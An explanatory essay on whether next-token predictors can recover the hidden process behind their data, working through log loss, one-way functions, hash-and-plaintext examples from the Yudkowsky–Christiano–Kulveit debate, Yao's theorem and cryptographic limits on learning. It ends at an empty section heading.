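# Can sequence predictors learn the hidden process behind their data? Evidence from cryptographic test cases

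## What are a sequence predictor, a hidden generating process and a one-way function?

A sequence predictor reads symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The symbols can be coin tosses, digits or words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained as sequence predictors. Their developers feed them text and adjust them to give a higher probability to the word fragment that actually came next.

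The generating process, or generator, of such a sequence is the procedure, with all its inputs, that produced the symbols. The predictor receives only the symbols. For a page of English, the generator includes a person with memories and intentions, and nobody can write that procedure down. Researchers who ask whether accurate prediction requires recovering the generator have therefore turned to cryptography, where the rule is public and they can set the difficulty by choosing the length of a secret number. For example, a file that lists the hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a password, followed by the password itself, is easy to produce but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to predict.

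### Log loss

Predictors are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a symbol given probability 1/2, 10 bits for probability 1/1,024 and 0 bits for probability 1. The losses along a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a technique called arithmetic coding uses the predictor's probabilities to compress the sequence into a file only a constant number of bits longer than the total log loss, so better predictions produce shorter files.

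How low can the loss go? Write P for the true probabilities of the source and Q for the predictor's. Then

expected log loss of Q = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P), the entropy of the source, is the average of log₂ 1/P(x), and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂ P(x)/Q(x), both taken over sequences x from the source. The identity only splits log₂ 1/Q(x) into two parts. Entropy belongs to the source and no predictor can reduce it. The divergence measures the predictor's error. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P agree.

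A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 4, or 0.811 bits per toss. A predictor that treats the coin as fair loses exactly 1 bit per toss, so its divergence is 0.189 bits. One that gives heads a 90% probability loses 0.944 bits on average, of which 0.133 is avoidable. A predictor that gives heads 75% loses 0.811 bits, the lowest average possible, although it still guesses wrong on about a quarter of tosses.

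It follows that the true process, run without limits on computation, is the best possible predictor of its own output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same fact, that no model reaches a higher expected likelihood than the process that made the data. This holds only in expectation, because a wrong model can score higher by chance on a single run. It also assumes unlimited computation, because the formula ignores how long it takes to work out P.

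### A generator with a hidden starting value

A simple generator can turn one number between 0 and 15 into the next by multiplying it by 5, adding 3, and keeping the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 2, it produces 13, then 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on through all sixteen values and back to 2. If the generator prints 1 when the number is 8 or more and 0 when it is smaller, instead of the number itself, an observer first sees 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The current number is the generator's hidden state, and the starting value, here 2, is its seed. In a cipher, the secret key plays the role of the seed.

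An ideal predictor that is given the rule but not the seed starts with sixteen possible seeds. Eight lead to a 0 and eight to a 1, so it gives each symbol a probability of one half. The first symbol is 0, which adds a loss of 1 bit and leaves eight seeds. Three of those lead to a 1 next. The second symbol is 1, which adds log₂(8/3), or 1.415 bits. The remaining seeds are 1, 2 and 5, and only 2 produces a 0 in third place. The third symbol is 0, which adds log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The total loss is exactly 4 bits, the length of the seed in binary, and every symbol from the fourth on adds zero loss. Any other seed gives the same total after at most five symbols.

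If a random seed of k bits fixes the whole output, the output has at most k bits of entropy, however long it is. A million symbols from a 256-bit seed have less than 0.0003 bits of entropy per symbol. By the formula above, such a sequence is almost perfectly predictable.

The ideal predictor found the seed by listing the candidates and discarding those that did not fit. Pattern learning takes less computation and gets most of the same result by using a regularity in the printed bits. Eight steps of this rule always move the number by 8, so each printed bit is the opposite of the bit eight places earlier. A predictor that had learned only this regularity would be right from the ninth symbol on, without representing the multiplication or the seed. It would lose about 8 bits at the start instead of 4, and after that the two predictors would have the same loss.

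In the general task, which Goldberg and colleagues call sequence extrapolation, the predictor no longer has access to the rule. The source can be any randomized program within set limits on length and running time. The predictor reads the beginning of the output and must come close to the true distribution of the next block at most of the positions in the sequence.

### Functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert

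Searching through sixteen seeds is easy, but cryptography depends on functions for which the corresponding search is infeasible. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) quickly, in a time bounded by some polynomial in the length of x, while every efficient algorithm that receives f(x) for a randomly chosen x has only a negligible chance of finding x or any other input that gives the same output. A chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the input length as the inputs grow. The difficulty has to hold for typical inputs, so a function that is hard to invert only in rare cases is not one-way.

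Multiplying primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy on paper, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, and for primes with hundreds of digits no known method on a conventional computer is practical. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science. Impossibility results that rely on one-way functions are therefore conditional on their existence.

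A hash function maps a text of any length to a string of fixed length, called its hash or digest, which serves as a fingerprint. NIST, the United States standards agency, expects the hash functions it approves to be one-way and expects that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. NIST specifies that one of these functions, SHA-256, takes messages shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits and returns 256 bits. Any text that yields a particular hash is a preimage of it. Preimages are plentiful because there are far more texts than hashes, but they are hard to find if the function is one-way. Researchers believe SHA-256 is one-way because years of attacks have failed, but nobody has proved it.

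A brute-force attack tries every candidate, so it always succeeds eventually. A secret of k bits has 2ᵏ candidates, so each extra bit doubles the work. At a billion trials per second, trying every candidate takes about a millisecond for a 20-bit secret (about a million candidates) and 18 minutes for a 40-bit secret (about 1.1 trillion). A 256-bit secret has about 10⁷⁷ candidates and would take more than 10⁶⁰ years, or more than 10⁵¹ years with a billion such machines. On average, the search takes half as long. The search time depends on the number of possible inputs, not the length of the hash. If someone hashes a password of six lower-case letters with SHA-256, there are only 309 million candidates, and trying them all takes a third of a second.

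A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence. It is cryptographic if no efficient test can tell its output from truly random symbols with more than a negligible advantage, and weak otherwise. The rule modulo 16 is weak because comparing each bit with the one eight places back distinguishes its output from random bits. Stronger designs use methods from ciphers. For example, JAX, a software library for numerical computing, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, as Finzi and colleagues describe. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed of a cryptographic generator, but by a theorem about such generators, an efficient predictor does hardly better than guessing.

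### Transformers and written-out steps

In the experiments the predictor is usually a transformer, the type of neural network on which most current language models run. A transformer turns each symbol, or token, into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. At each position, a layer gathers information from earlier positions and recombines it. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, takes nearly the same amount of computation however hard the next token is to predict. Finzi and colleagues use the common estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token. A network with a billion parameters therefore performs about two billion operations, whether the next token is a comma or the first character of a preimage. If testing one candidate took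 a thousand operations, a 20-bit search would in theory fit within one forward pass, while a 40-bit search would need about 500,000 times as many operations as the pass provides.

The operations also have to fit into the model's layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe a forward pass as a shallow circuit in which information moves up at most as many steps as there are layers, and that a longer input makes wider but not deeper. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, a long enough calculation needs more layers than the model has.

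A model can get around this by writing down intermediate results in a chain of thought, a series of tokens it produces before its answer. Each token is fed back in as input, so each one adds a forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that for any problem an ordinary step-by-step computer (formally, a Turing machine) can decide in t steps, some transformer can decide it with a chain whose length is proportional to t. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) builds on this result. It proves that once chains are at least as long as the input, even slightly faster growth in their length lets transformers solve problems they could not solve with the shorter chains.

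None of this lets a transformer break a one-way function. An ordinary computer can in turn simulate the transformer, taking roughly t² steps for a chain of t tokens. A transformer that writes a chain of polynomial length is therefore an efficient algorithm, which the definition of a one-way function already covers. Its trained weights don't change this, at least under the stricter definition that Finzi and colleagues adopt, which allows the attacker a polynomial amount of prepared advice for each input length.

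He and colleagues measured what the chain contributes. They trained small transformers to multiply lists of elements from a group of 60 permutations. No shallow circuit is known to do better than guessing at this task when the list is long. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, up to 128 elements, but their accuracy fell to one in 60, the rate of guessing, when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain could solve only short lists. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of openly available reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in a single pass.

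### Three separate questions

A predictor can fail on a sequence for three unrelated reasons, and it is easy to take one for another.

The sequence may be unpredictable in principle, which depends only on its entropy. No predictor can average less than 0.811 bits of loss per toss of the biased coin, however much computation it uses. But a predictor with unlimited computation can predict output generated from a 256-bit seed with almost no loss after the first few hundred symbols.

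A sequence may also be predictable with unlimited computing time but not with a limited amount. If the generator behind that 256-bit seed is cryptographic, no efficient predictor can predict its output noticeably better than fair coin tosses, so the lowest average loss it can reach is one bit per symbol or very close to it.

Finally, a fast and accurate predictor may exist without training ever finding it. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which should lower the loss a little, but some short rules that are quick to compute don't lower the loss until the network has learned the whole rule. Theorems about what transformers can compute usually prove only that suitable weights exist. He and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from their own question of what one already trained transformer can do. Finzi and colleagues limit their observer by running time, but mention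 that one could instead limit it to the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network. Nobody knows how to describe that set of models for most networks.

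## Is predicting a text harder than producing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting some texts takes more ability than writing them. GPTs are OpenAI's language models. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and training scores them on how well they predict the exact text that came next. Yudkowsky therefore rejected the conclusion that they can at best write as well as those people.

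### Lists that are easy to write and hard to predict

Yudkowsky's first example is a list on the internet of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,051 and has to predict 83. It can then get 97 by division, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first factor. His second example is a hash followed by its plaintext, the text that somebody hashed. Producing such a pair takes one run of the hash function, but predicting the text from the hash means finding a preimage.

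Yudkowsky argued that no law prevents a sequence from requiring more ability to predict than it took to generate, though he did not expect GPTs to factor large numbers.

Yudkowsky contrasted prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Even if the second network could compute hashes, the first could pass its check by choosing a text, hashing it and printing the hash before the text. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the comparison in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If the first network has to continue a given text, he wrote, its task is even harder than prediction. It would have to find an actual preimage of the hash in that text, while a predictor can spread its probability over all the candidates and incur some loss.

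The remaining examples come from ordinary writing. A scientific paper reports results that perhaps no human could have forecast. Predicting which mistake a writer will make is different from being prone to make it. An author may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. In the last example, someone makes up nonsense words, and an imaginary predictor that has read all of that person's posts gives the next word a probability of 20%. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs have a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking like humans.

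### Sutskever's murder mystery

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that training may look like learning statistical correlations, but that a network that compresses them really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He was speaking to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after GPT-4's release (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he disputed the idea that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance.

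*Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2026), a critique of Sutskever's metaphors, objects that he describes data compression as if it were conscious comprehension. This objection applies to the word "understand", which Sutskever also used. When researchers know the process behind a network's data, they can test the narrower question of whether the network represents that process.

Sutskever's example is a murder mystery in which the detective names the murderer on the last page, and the model has to predict the name. The example resembles the hash pairs because a novelist can choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit, while the reader gets the clues first.

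But a model could predict the murderer's name fairly well without solving the crime. With eight suspects, a reader who has no idea loses 3 bits, while one who has worked out the solution loses almost nothing. A third reader might follow no clues but know which sort of character is usually guilty in such books. If that knowledge gives the murderer a probability of one half, this reader loses 1 bit. Hashes are a cleaner test because, as far as anyone knows, SHA-256 leaves no such regularities to exploit.

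### The loss on a hash and its plaintext

Suppose the plaintext is 40 random bits and the hash is its 256-bit SHA-256 digest. The plaintext determines the hash, so the pair has 40 bits of entropy whichever comes first.

A predictor with unlimited computation also loses 40 bits in either order. If the text comes first, it loses 40 bits on the text, computes the hash and loses nothing more. If the hash comes first, it can list all 2⁴⁰ plaintexts with their hashes and give each of these hashes a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The hash then costs 40 bits rather than 256, and the predictor finds the text in its list at no further cost. (Two of the plaintexts could share a hash, but the chance is below one in 10⁵⁰.)

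When computation is limited, the loss depends on whether the text or its hash comes first. If the text comes first, a model that can compute the hash still loses only 40 bits. A model that cannot must treat the hash as 256 random bits, for a total loss of 296. If the hash comes first, an efficient predictor loses 256 bits on the hash and 40 on the text, again 296 in total.

| Predictor | Order | Loss on the text | Loss on the hash | Total |
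|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | Text first | 40 bits | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| Unlimited computation | Hash first | 0 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Can compute the hash | Text first | 40 bits | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| Cannot compute the hash | Text first | 40 bits | 256 bits | 296 bits |
| Cannot search 2⁴⁰ candidates | Hash first | 40 bits | 256 bits | 296 bits |

"Efficient" here describes a predictor that cannot try a trillion candidates, such as a billion-parameter network in one forward pass. The last row assumes, without proof, that the hash looks random and reveals nothing about the text to anyone who has not searched. The figure of 296 is a few bits too high, because a predictor that can compute hashes could test the few remaining candidates near the end of the text.

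The expected loss of 296 bits consists of 40 bits of entropy and 256 bits of divergence. People who can hash a text but cannot search would do no better at predicting each other's hash-first lists. So someone who can produce the pairs may still incur 256 bits of avoidable loss when predicting each one, and this part of Yudkowsky's argument follows from simple arithmetic.

The difficulty depends on the order, though. When the text comes before its hash, a predictor needs only the hash function that the author used. Tom Shlomi commented under Yudkowsky's post that a model that predicts each step of a computation from the steps before it need not do better than the original computation, but that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training texts listed the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs, he wrote, a good enough predictor could solve any problem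 whose solutions are quick to check. He added that limits on training and architecture would almost certainly prevent this.

### What a limited system would learn

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that predicting internet text does not cap a model at human ability, but disagreed with parts of his reasoning. In a long comment on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he wrote that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function rewards. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers and would benefit from succeeding, but we can infer little about their abilities from that. In the same discussion, he offered readers a million dollars if they could prove that P ≠ NP within five minutes, then asked whether the offer had made them any smarter.

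Kulveit argued that humans and GPTs both have limited computation and need to use it where it reduces prediction error the most. He called this cognitive economy. A system that does this would use little computation on a string introduced as a list of random numbers, especially if predicting it meant inverting a computationally demanding process. Some human errors are random, and predicting them would be like predicting the lottery. Others are systematic and can be worth predicting, which a system can often do by running the same process that led to them.

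By a rough calculation, a model would gain little from inverting hashes. Suppose that a training set of a trillion tokens contains a thousand of the hash-first pairs above. Their avoidable loss totals 256,000 bits, or about 0.00000026 bits per token. Learning a small regularity in ordinary prose that saved a millionth of a bit per token would reduce the total loss about four times as much. Another commenter on LessWrong, arguing only by analogy with evolution, similarly expected that training would favour the many easier sequences and that the model would memorise the hard ones it saw more than once.

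In Christiano's example, a rock paper scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted move and chooses at random still wins a third of the time, which takes no skill. Similarly, a model that loses 296 bits on a hash-first pair has learned how long a hash is and which characters can appear in it, but nothing about how to invert it.

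### Can "being a human" be easier than a prediction task?

Kulveit also thought that Yudkowsky's comparison between the GPT task and being a human was a type error, meaning that the two cannot be ranked against each other. Being a human has no agreed scoring rule. One could score a brain on how well it predicts the signals from its own retina. But Kulveit argued that predicting those signals perfectly is just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since both require understanding everything that can be understood about the world.

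There is also no clear order between the levels that humans and GPT-4 actually reach. A human would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at the human's task of functioning as a human. Finding a task that only one mind can do isn't enough to rank it above another. Kulveit pointed out that his phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can remember, but that humans can do plenty of things the phone can't. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on text prediction is probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

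Yudkowsky replied in the LessWrong discussion that he was answering the specific argument that a system trained to imitate human text has no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it. By "harder than being an actual human" he meant that being a human is not enough to solve the GPT task. Kulveit agreed that the imitation argument fails, but still thought this step in the post was invalid.

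The narrower claim, that abilities beyond those of humans can lower a model's loss, doesn't require measuring minds on a common scale. Nobody is known to be able to invert SHA-256 on a random 256-bit input, and a model that could would have a lower loss on some possible texts.

The disagreement came up again when LessWrong reviewed its posts from 2023. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused Yudkowsky of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Another commenter took the disputed sentence to mean only that the task leaves room to improve on human performance, which is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading. Read that way, the claim is correct but not specific to GPTs. The first reviewer also said the question was academic by 2024, because developers were supplementing plain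 text prediction with synthetic data and training on human feedback. Forum posts were still linking to Yudkowsky's argument in May 2026.

### Predicting the outcome or predicting the person

Christiano accepted that GPTs are predictors and that they would become much smarter than humans in the limit. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. The loss function does not determine which.

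Christiano suggested comparing two ways of forecasting a news story. In one, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the other, it predicts the words of a person thinking through the story step by step, and that person's conclusion is the forecast. If the second method works better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans use, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought copied human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable work. He also expected AI to transform the world well before models reach the point where human steps no longer help them, so he considered the question empirical.

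NIST has published every step of SHA-256, so a model could learn to compute the hash of a given text by writing out those steps. But nobody has published a practical way to recover a long random input from its SHA-256 hash, so a model that predicts what people would write has no method to copy for that task.

A commenter called titotal thought that training a model to predict would hold it back even where better methods exist. He argued that a GPT trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. Shlomi replied that if the training records named the winner before the moves, one could begin a new game's record by stating that White wins and get superhuman play.

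Exact prediction would not guarantee that. Suppose that in a certain position humans playing White choose a strong move 30% of the time and win 60% of those games, and otherwise choose a weaker move and win 40%. In the games that White won, the strong move appears with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39%. A perfect predictor told at the start that White won would therefore choose the strong move 39% of the time instead of 30%, but would still choose the weaker move more often. This increase, repeated over a whole game, may give play well above the average, but how far above depends on which moves humans try and how often those moves lead to a win.

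### Imitators, simulators and predictors

The post ends by calling GPTs predictors rather than imitators or simulators. In this debate, an imitator produces text of the same kind as its examples. "Simulator" comes from janus's essay *Simulators*, which used the word for any model trained to predict its data. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the blog Astral Codex Ten's analogy, GPT simulates how texts play out under the rules and genres of language, as physics simulates how events play out under physical law.

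One LessWrong commenter used a coin to distinguish simulation from prediction. Simulating a coin only requires producing heads half the time, which is much easier than predicting how a particular coin will land.

Another used hashes to show where the word "simulator" can mislead. The commenter argued that a GPT trained on hash-first pairs will generate a new pair by printing a meaningless string of the right form, followed by an unrelated text. The model could easily produce a valid pair by choosing a text internally, computing its hash, and printing the hash before the text, but training would remove this method even from a model that started with it.

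Training penalizes a model for predicting the hash of a text it has selected itself. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. A model that gives each value the same probability has an average loss of 4 bits per character. Suppose the model instead internally selects a text and gives the first character of that text's hash a probability of 90%. The hash in the training data belongs to a different text, so that character is right only one time in sixteen. The average loss on the first character rises to about 6.8 bits, and training pushes the model back towards equal probabilities.

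An exact predictor would not have this problem. It would give positive probability only to the hashes of possible plaintexts, so any hash it generated would be valid, and it would then give the matching text a probability of 1. But an efficient predictor that has reached the lowest loss available to it, about 296 bits, generates pairs that anyone with a hash program can recognise as fake. It cannot produce a valid pair, which takes only one run of that program. On hash-first data, learning even the easy direction of the function could save it only a few bits at the end of each text.

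A second commenter objected that the text might be guessable, and the first agreed that the argument works only for texts with high entropy. If all the plaintexts came from a list of 1,000 common passwords, for example, a model could memorise the 1,000 hashes. It could then generate valid pairs and predict them with a loss of about 10 bits per pair, but it would still have no general method for inverting the function.

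Other participants saw no conflict between "predictor" and "simulator", because repeated sampling turns a predictor into a simulator. That is fair if "simulator" describes how people use a model to generate text, but the word is a poor guide to the model's internal computation. The hash pairs show that a model can predict as well as its computation allows without running anything like the process that produced its data.

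### What follows from the loss alone?

To reach the lowest expected loss on hash-first pairs, a predictor must do something equivalent to inverting the hash. The loss can therefore reward abilities that whoever produced the pairs did not have, regardless of the network or training method. The only further assumption is that the hash is hard to invert. If someone found a fast way to invert SHA-256, predicting the pairs would be about as easy as producing them.

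Whether a model will acquire such abilities depends on training. In the review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one defender of the post said that it was really about the gradient, the direction in which small changes to a network's weights reduce the loss, and that at a human level of ability the gradient still points towards greater ability. That is plausible for much ordinary text, where a slightly better grasp of people or experiments should give slightly better predictions. It is much less plausible for hashes, because a network slightly closer to a method for inverting SHA-256 probably predicts no better than before. The hash pairs are therefore good evidence that reaching the lowest possible loss takes more than human ability, but they give little reason to think that training leads there.

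Yudkowsky's expectation that GPTs would not think like humans also needs evidence about networks. Kulveit noted that limits on computation and architecture could lead a model towards human ways of thinking or away from them. Sutskever's claim needs even more evidence, since a low loss alone does not show how a model achieved it. For example, a model can predict the generator modulo 16 without representing its seed.

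*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, distinguishes the task that shaped a system from the way the system works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input. The post's AI example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and makes comparisons by rotating such curves. Here next-token training produced an internal representation of something the text never states. But line length is a far easier target than a preimage, because even a rough character count improves the prediction.

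Sutskever has since become more critical of what the models learn. In a second interview with Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that they generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

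## Which generated sequences can no efficient predictor predict?

The loss of 296 bits on a hash and its plaintext depended on the assumption that the hash looks random to any predictor that cannot search. For cryptographic generators, there is a theorem that if no efficient test can tell the output from random bits, then no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance, and vice versa.

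Cryptographers call this Yao's theorem, after the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and usually cite his 1982 paper. According to Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, the theorem isn't in that paper. Yao was still asking there whether a generator he knew to be unpredictable would pass every test, and he apparently found the proof later and never published it.

### From a test to a prediction

A statistical test is any polynomial-time algorithm that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the generator's output, for a random seed, and how often it does so on truly random bits. A cryptographic generator has to pass every such test, not just those on a fixed list. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives the example of a generator like the one modulo 16, except that it works modulo a prime p and outputs only the last binary digit.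 It passes the traditional tests, but about log₂ p bits of its output are enough to recover the seed efficiently.

One half of Yao's theorem is easy to prove. Given a predictor, a test can run it on part of the string and output 1 if its guess matches the next bit. On random bits, the guess is right half the time. If the predictor does better on the generator's output, the test has an advantage in distinguishing that output from random bits.

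The other half is that a string passes every efficient test if no efficient predictor can guess the next bit from the earlier ones. This is less obvious, because a test can look at the whole string at once. In Reyzin's example, a person encrypts letters by combining them with pseudorandom bits, and always begins with "Dear" and ends with "Sincerely". An eavesdropper can work out the bits at both ends and use them to attack the middle.

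The proof uses a method called the hybrid argument. Suppose a test T has an advantage of ε on strings of m bits. Start with the generator's output and replace its bits by random ones, one at a time, from the end. This gives a series of mixed strings, or hybrids. Hybrid i has i bits from the generator followed by m − i random bits, so hybrid m is the generator's output and hybrid 0 is entirely random. Let pᵢ be the probability that T outputs 1 on hybrid i. Then

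(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₘ − pₘ₋₁) = pₘ − p₀ = ε

if T outputs 1 more often on the generator's output. (If it does so less often, swap its two answers.) There are m differences and they add up to ε, so at least one of them is ε/m or more.

Suppose this happens between hybrid j and hybrid j + 1. A predictor for bit j + 1 can then work as follows:

1. Read the first j bits of the generator's output.
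2. Choose a bit g by tossing a coin, and put it in position j + 1.
3. Fill the remaining positions with random bits and run T on the result.
4. If T outputs 1, predict g. Otherwise predict the opposite of g.

Let a be the probability that T outputs 1 when g is the correct bit, and b the probability when it is wrong. The coin is correct half the time, so the prediction is right with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

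With the correct bit in place, the string is hybrid j + 1, so pⱼ₊₁ = a. In hybrid j that bit is random, so pⱼ = ½(a + b). Subtracting gives pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ = ½(a − b), which is the predictor's edge over guessing. The test's advantage therefore yields a predictor that is right with probability at least ½ + ε/m. The predictor also works without being given j, because a position chosen at random gives an edge of ε/m on average.

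The generator modulo 16 illustrates this. Suppose a test reads 16 bits and outputs 1 if each of the last eight is the opposite of the bit eight places earlier. It always outputs 1 on the generator's output, but on random bits it does so with probability 1/256. The probability stays at 1/256 up to hybrid 8, then doubles with each further bit from the generator until it reaches 1. The last step, from 1/2 to 1, yields a predictor that always gets the sixteenth bit right. The ninth bit is just as predictable, but its step is only 1/256 because the random bits after it nearly always make the test output 0. So the construction proves that some predictor beats guessing, but the predictor it yields may be far from the best one.

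An eavesdropper who sees the bits before and after a missing bit also can't efficiently guess it better than chance. If she could, comparing her guesses with the actual bits would be an efficient test that the generator fails, but a cryptographic generator passes every such test. For the same reason, as Reyzin proves, the generator's bits are just as unpredictable in reverse order.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) shows that programs that generate sequences one token at a time cannot perform many standard cryptographic tasks, including pseudorandom generation, if they keep only a small private state between tokens. A program that stores the seed can easily compute the next bit, but one that stores too little has to work it out from the bits already printed, just as an outside predictor would.

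### Learning a function from examples

A user reads a generator's output from the beginning. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) extended pseudorandomness to functions that give direct access to any part of a sequence far too long to write down. For example, a table of a random function from 128-bit inputs to 128-bit outputs has 2¹²⁸ rows. A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a short key K. Anyone with the key can compute F_K(x) quickly, but no efficient observer without it can distinguish F_K from a random function, even after choosing inputs and seeing the outputs.

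Their construction, which Bogdanov and Rosen date to 1984 in *Pseudorandom Functions*, works with any generator that doubles the length of its seed. The generator first stretches the key to twice its length, and the first bit of the input x selects the left or right half as the next seed. The second bit selects a half of that seed's output, and the process repeats for each remaining bit. For a 128-bit input, 128 runs of the generator lead to one of 2¹²⁸ possible end points.

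Suppose a predictor reads x₁, F_K(x₁), x₂, F_K(x₂) and so on, with random inputs and the same key throughout. Even with as many examples as it has time to read, it cannot predict the value at a new input noticeably better than chance. With a truly random function, the earlier values would contain no information about the new one, so a predictor that did noticeably better could be used to tell F_K from a random function.

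Learning theorists state such limits in the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the learner receives random inputs, each paired with the value of an unknown function from a known class. With high probability, it must output a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of new inputs from the same source. The hypothesis can take any form that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

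Earlier hardness results often depended on the form of the hypothesis. For example, learning an "or" of two "and" conditions is NP-hard if the learner must write its hypothesis in that form, but can be done efficiently if it may use another form. We could infer little about neural networks from a hardness result that depends on form, because they represent functions in their own way. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, therefore looked for functions that no efficient learner can predict, whatever form its hypothesis takes. Work on pseudorandom functions had already shown that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, but Kearns and Valiant wanted much simpler functions.

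They got them from public-key encryption, by treating an eavesdropper, Eve, as a learning algorithm. Suppose Alice publishes the rule "cube the message and keep the remainder after division by 55". Bob encrypts 7 as 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Alice knows that 55 = 5 × 11, and she uses these factors to calculate the decryption exponent, 27. Raising 13 to the power 27 and keeping the remainder after division by 55 gives back 7. Eve doesn't know the factors, but she can make as many training examples of the decryption function as she likes. For instance, she can encrypt 2 as 8, which gives her the example (8, 2).

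If Eve could learn decryption from these examples, she could read Bob's messages. She can learn it when the modulus is 55, but learning it when the modulus is a product of two large primes would break RSA. Her data have the same form as Yudkowsky's hash list, with the output before the input, and an unlimited supply doesn't help her. The decryption function isn't too complicated to represent, since Alice computes it with a short program.

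Kearns and Valiant refined this idea to show that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits could be used to invert RSA and factor certain large numbers. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing. Threshold circuits are a simplified kind of neural network. So, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient training procedure can always find a small network that computes a function accurately from examples of that function, even when one exists. The result concerns whole classes of functions and doesn't imply that a typical member is hard to learn. Goldberg and colleagues note that the most general learning tasks are intractable under cryptographic conjectures, while more restricted ones are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

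Researchers still use this method for language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) uses a problem about noisy parities to derive a limit on how closely any efficient learner can approach the best simple autoregressive model when no such model fits the data exactly. The limit also applies to learners that use other kinds of models.

The examples can also reveal too much for such a proof to work. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that a function that is hard to learn from questions and answers alone may become easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. For example, if Alice published a worked calculation of 13²⁷, Eve could copy the exponent.

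### Entropy and structure for a limited observer

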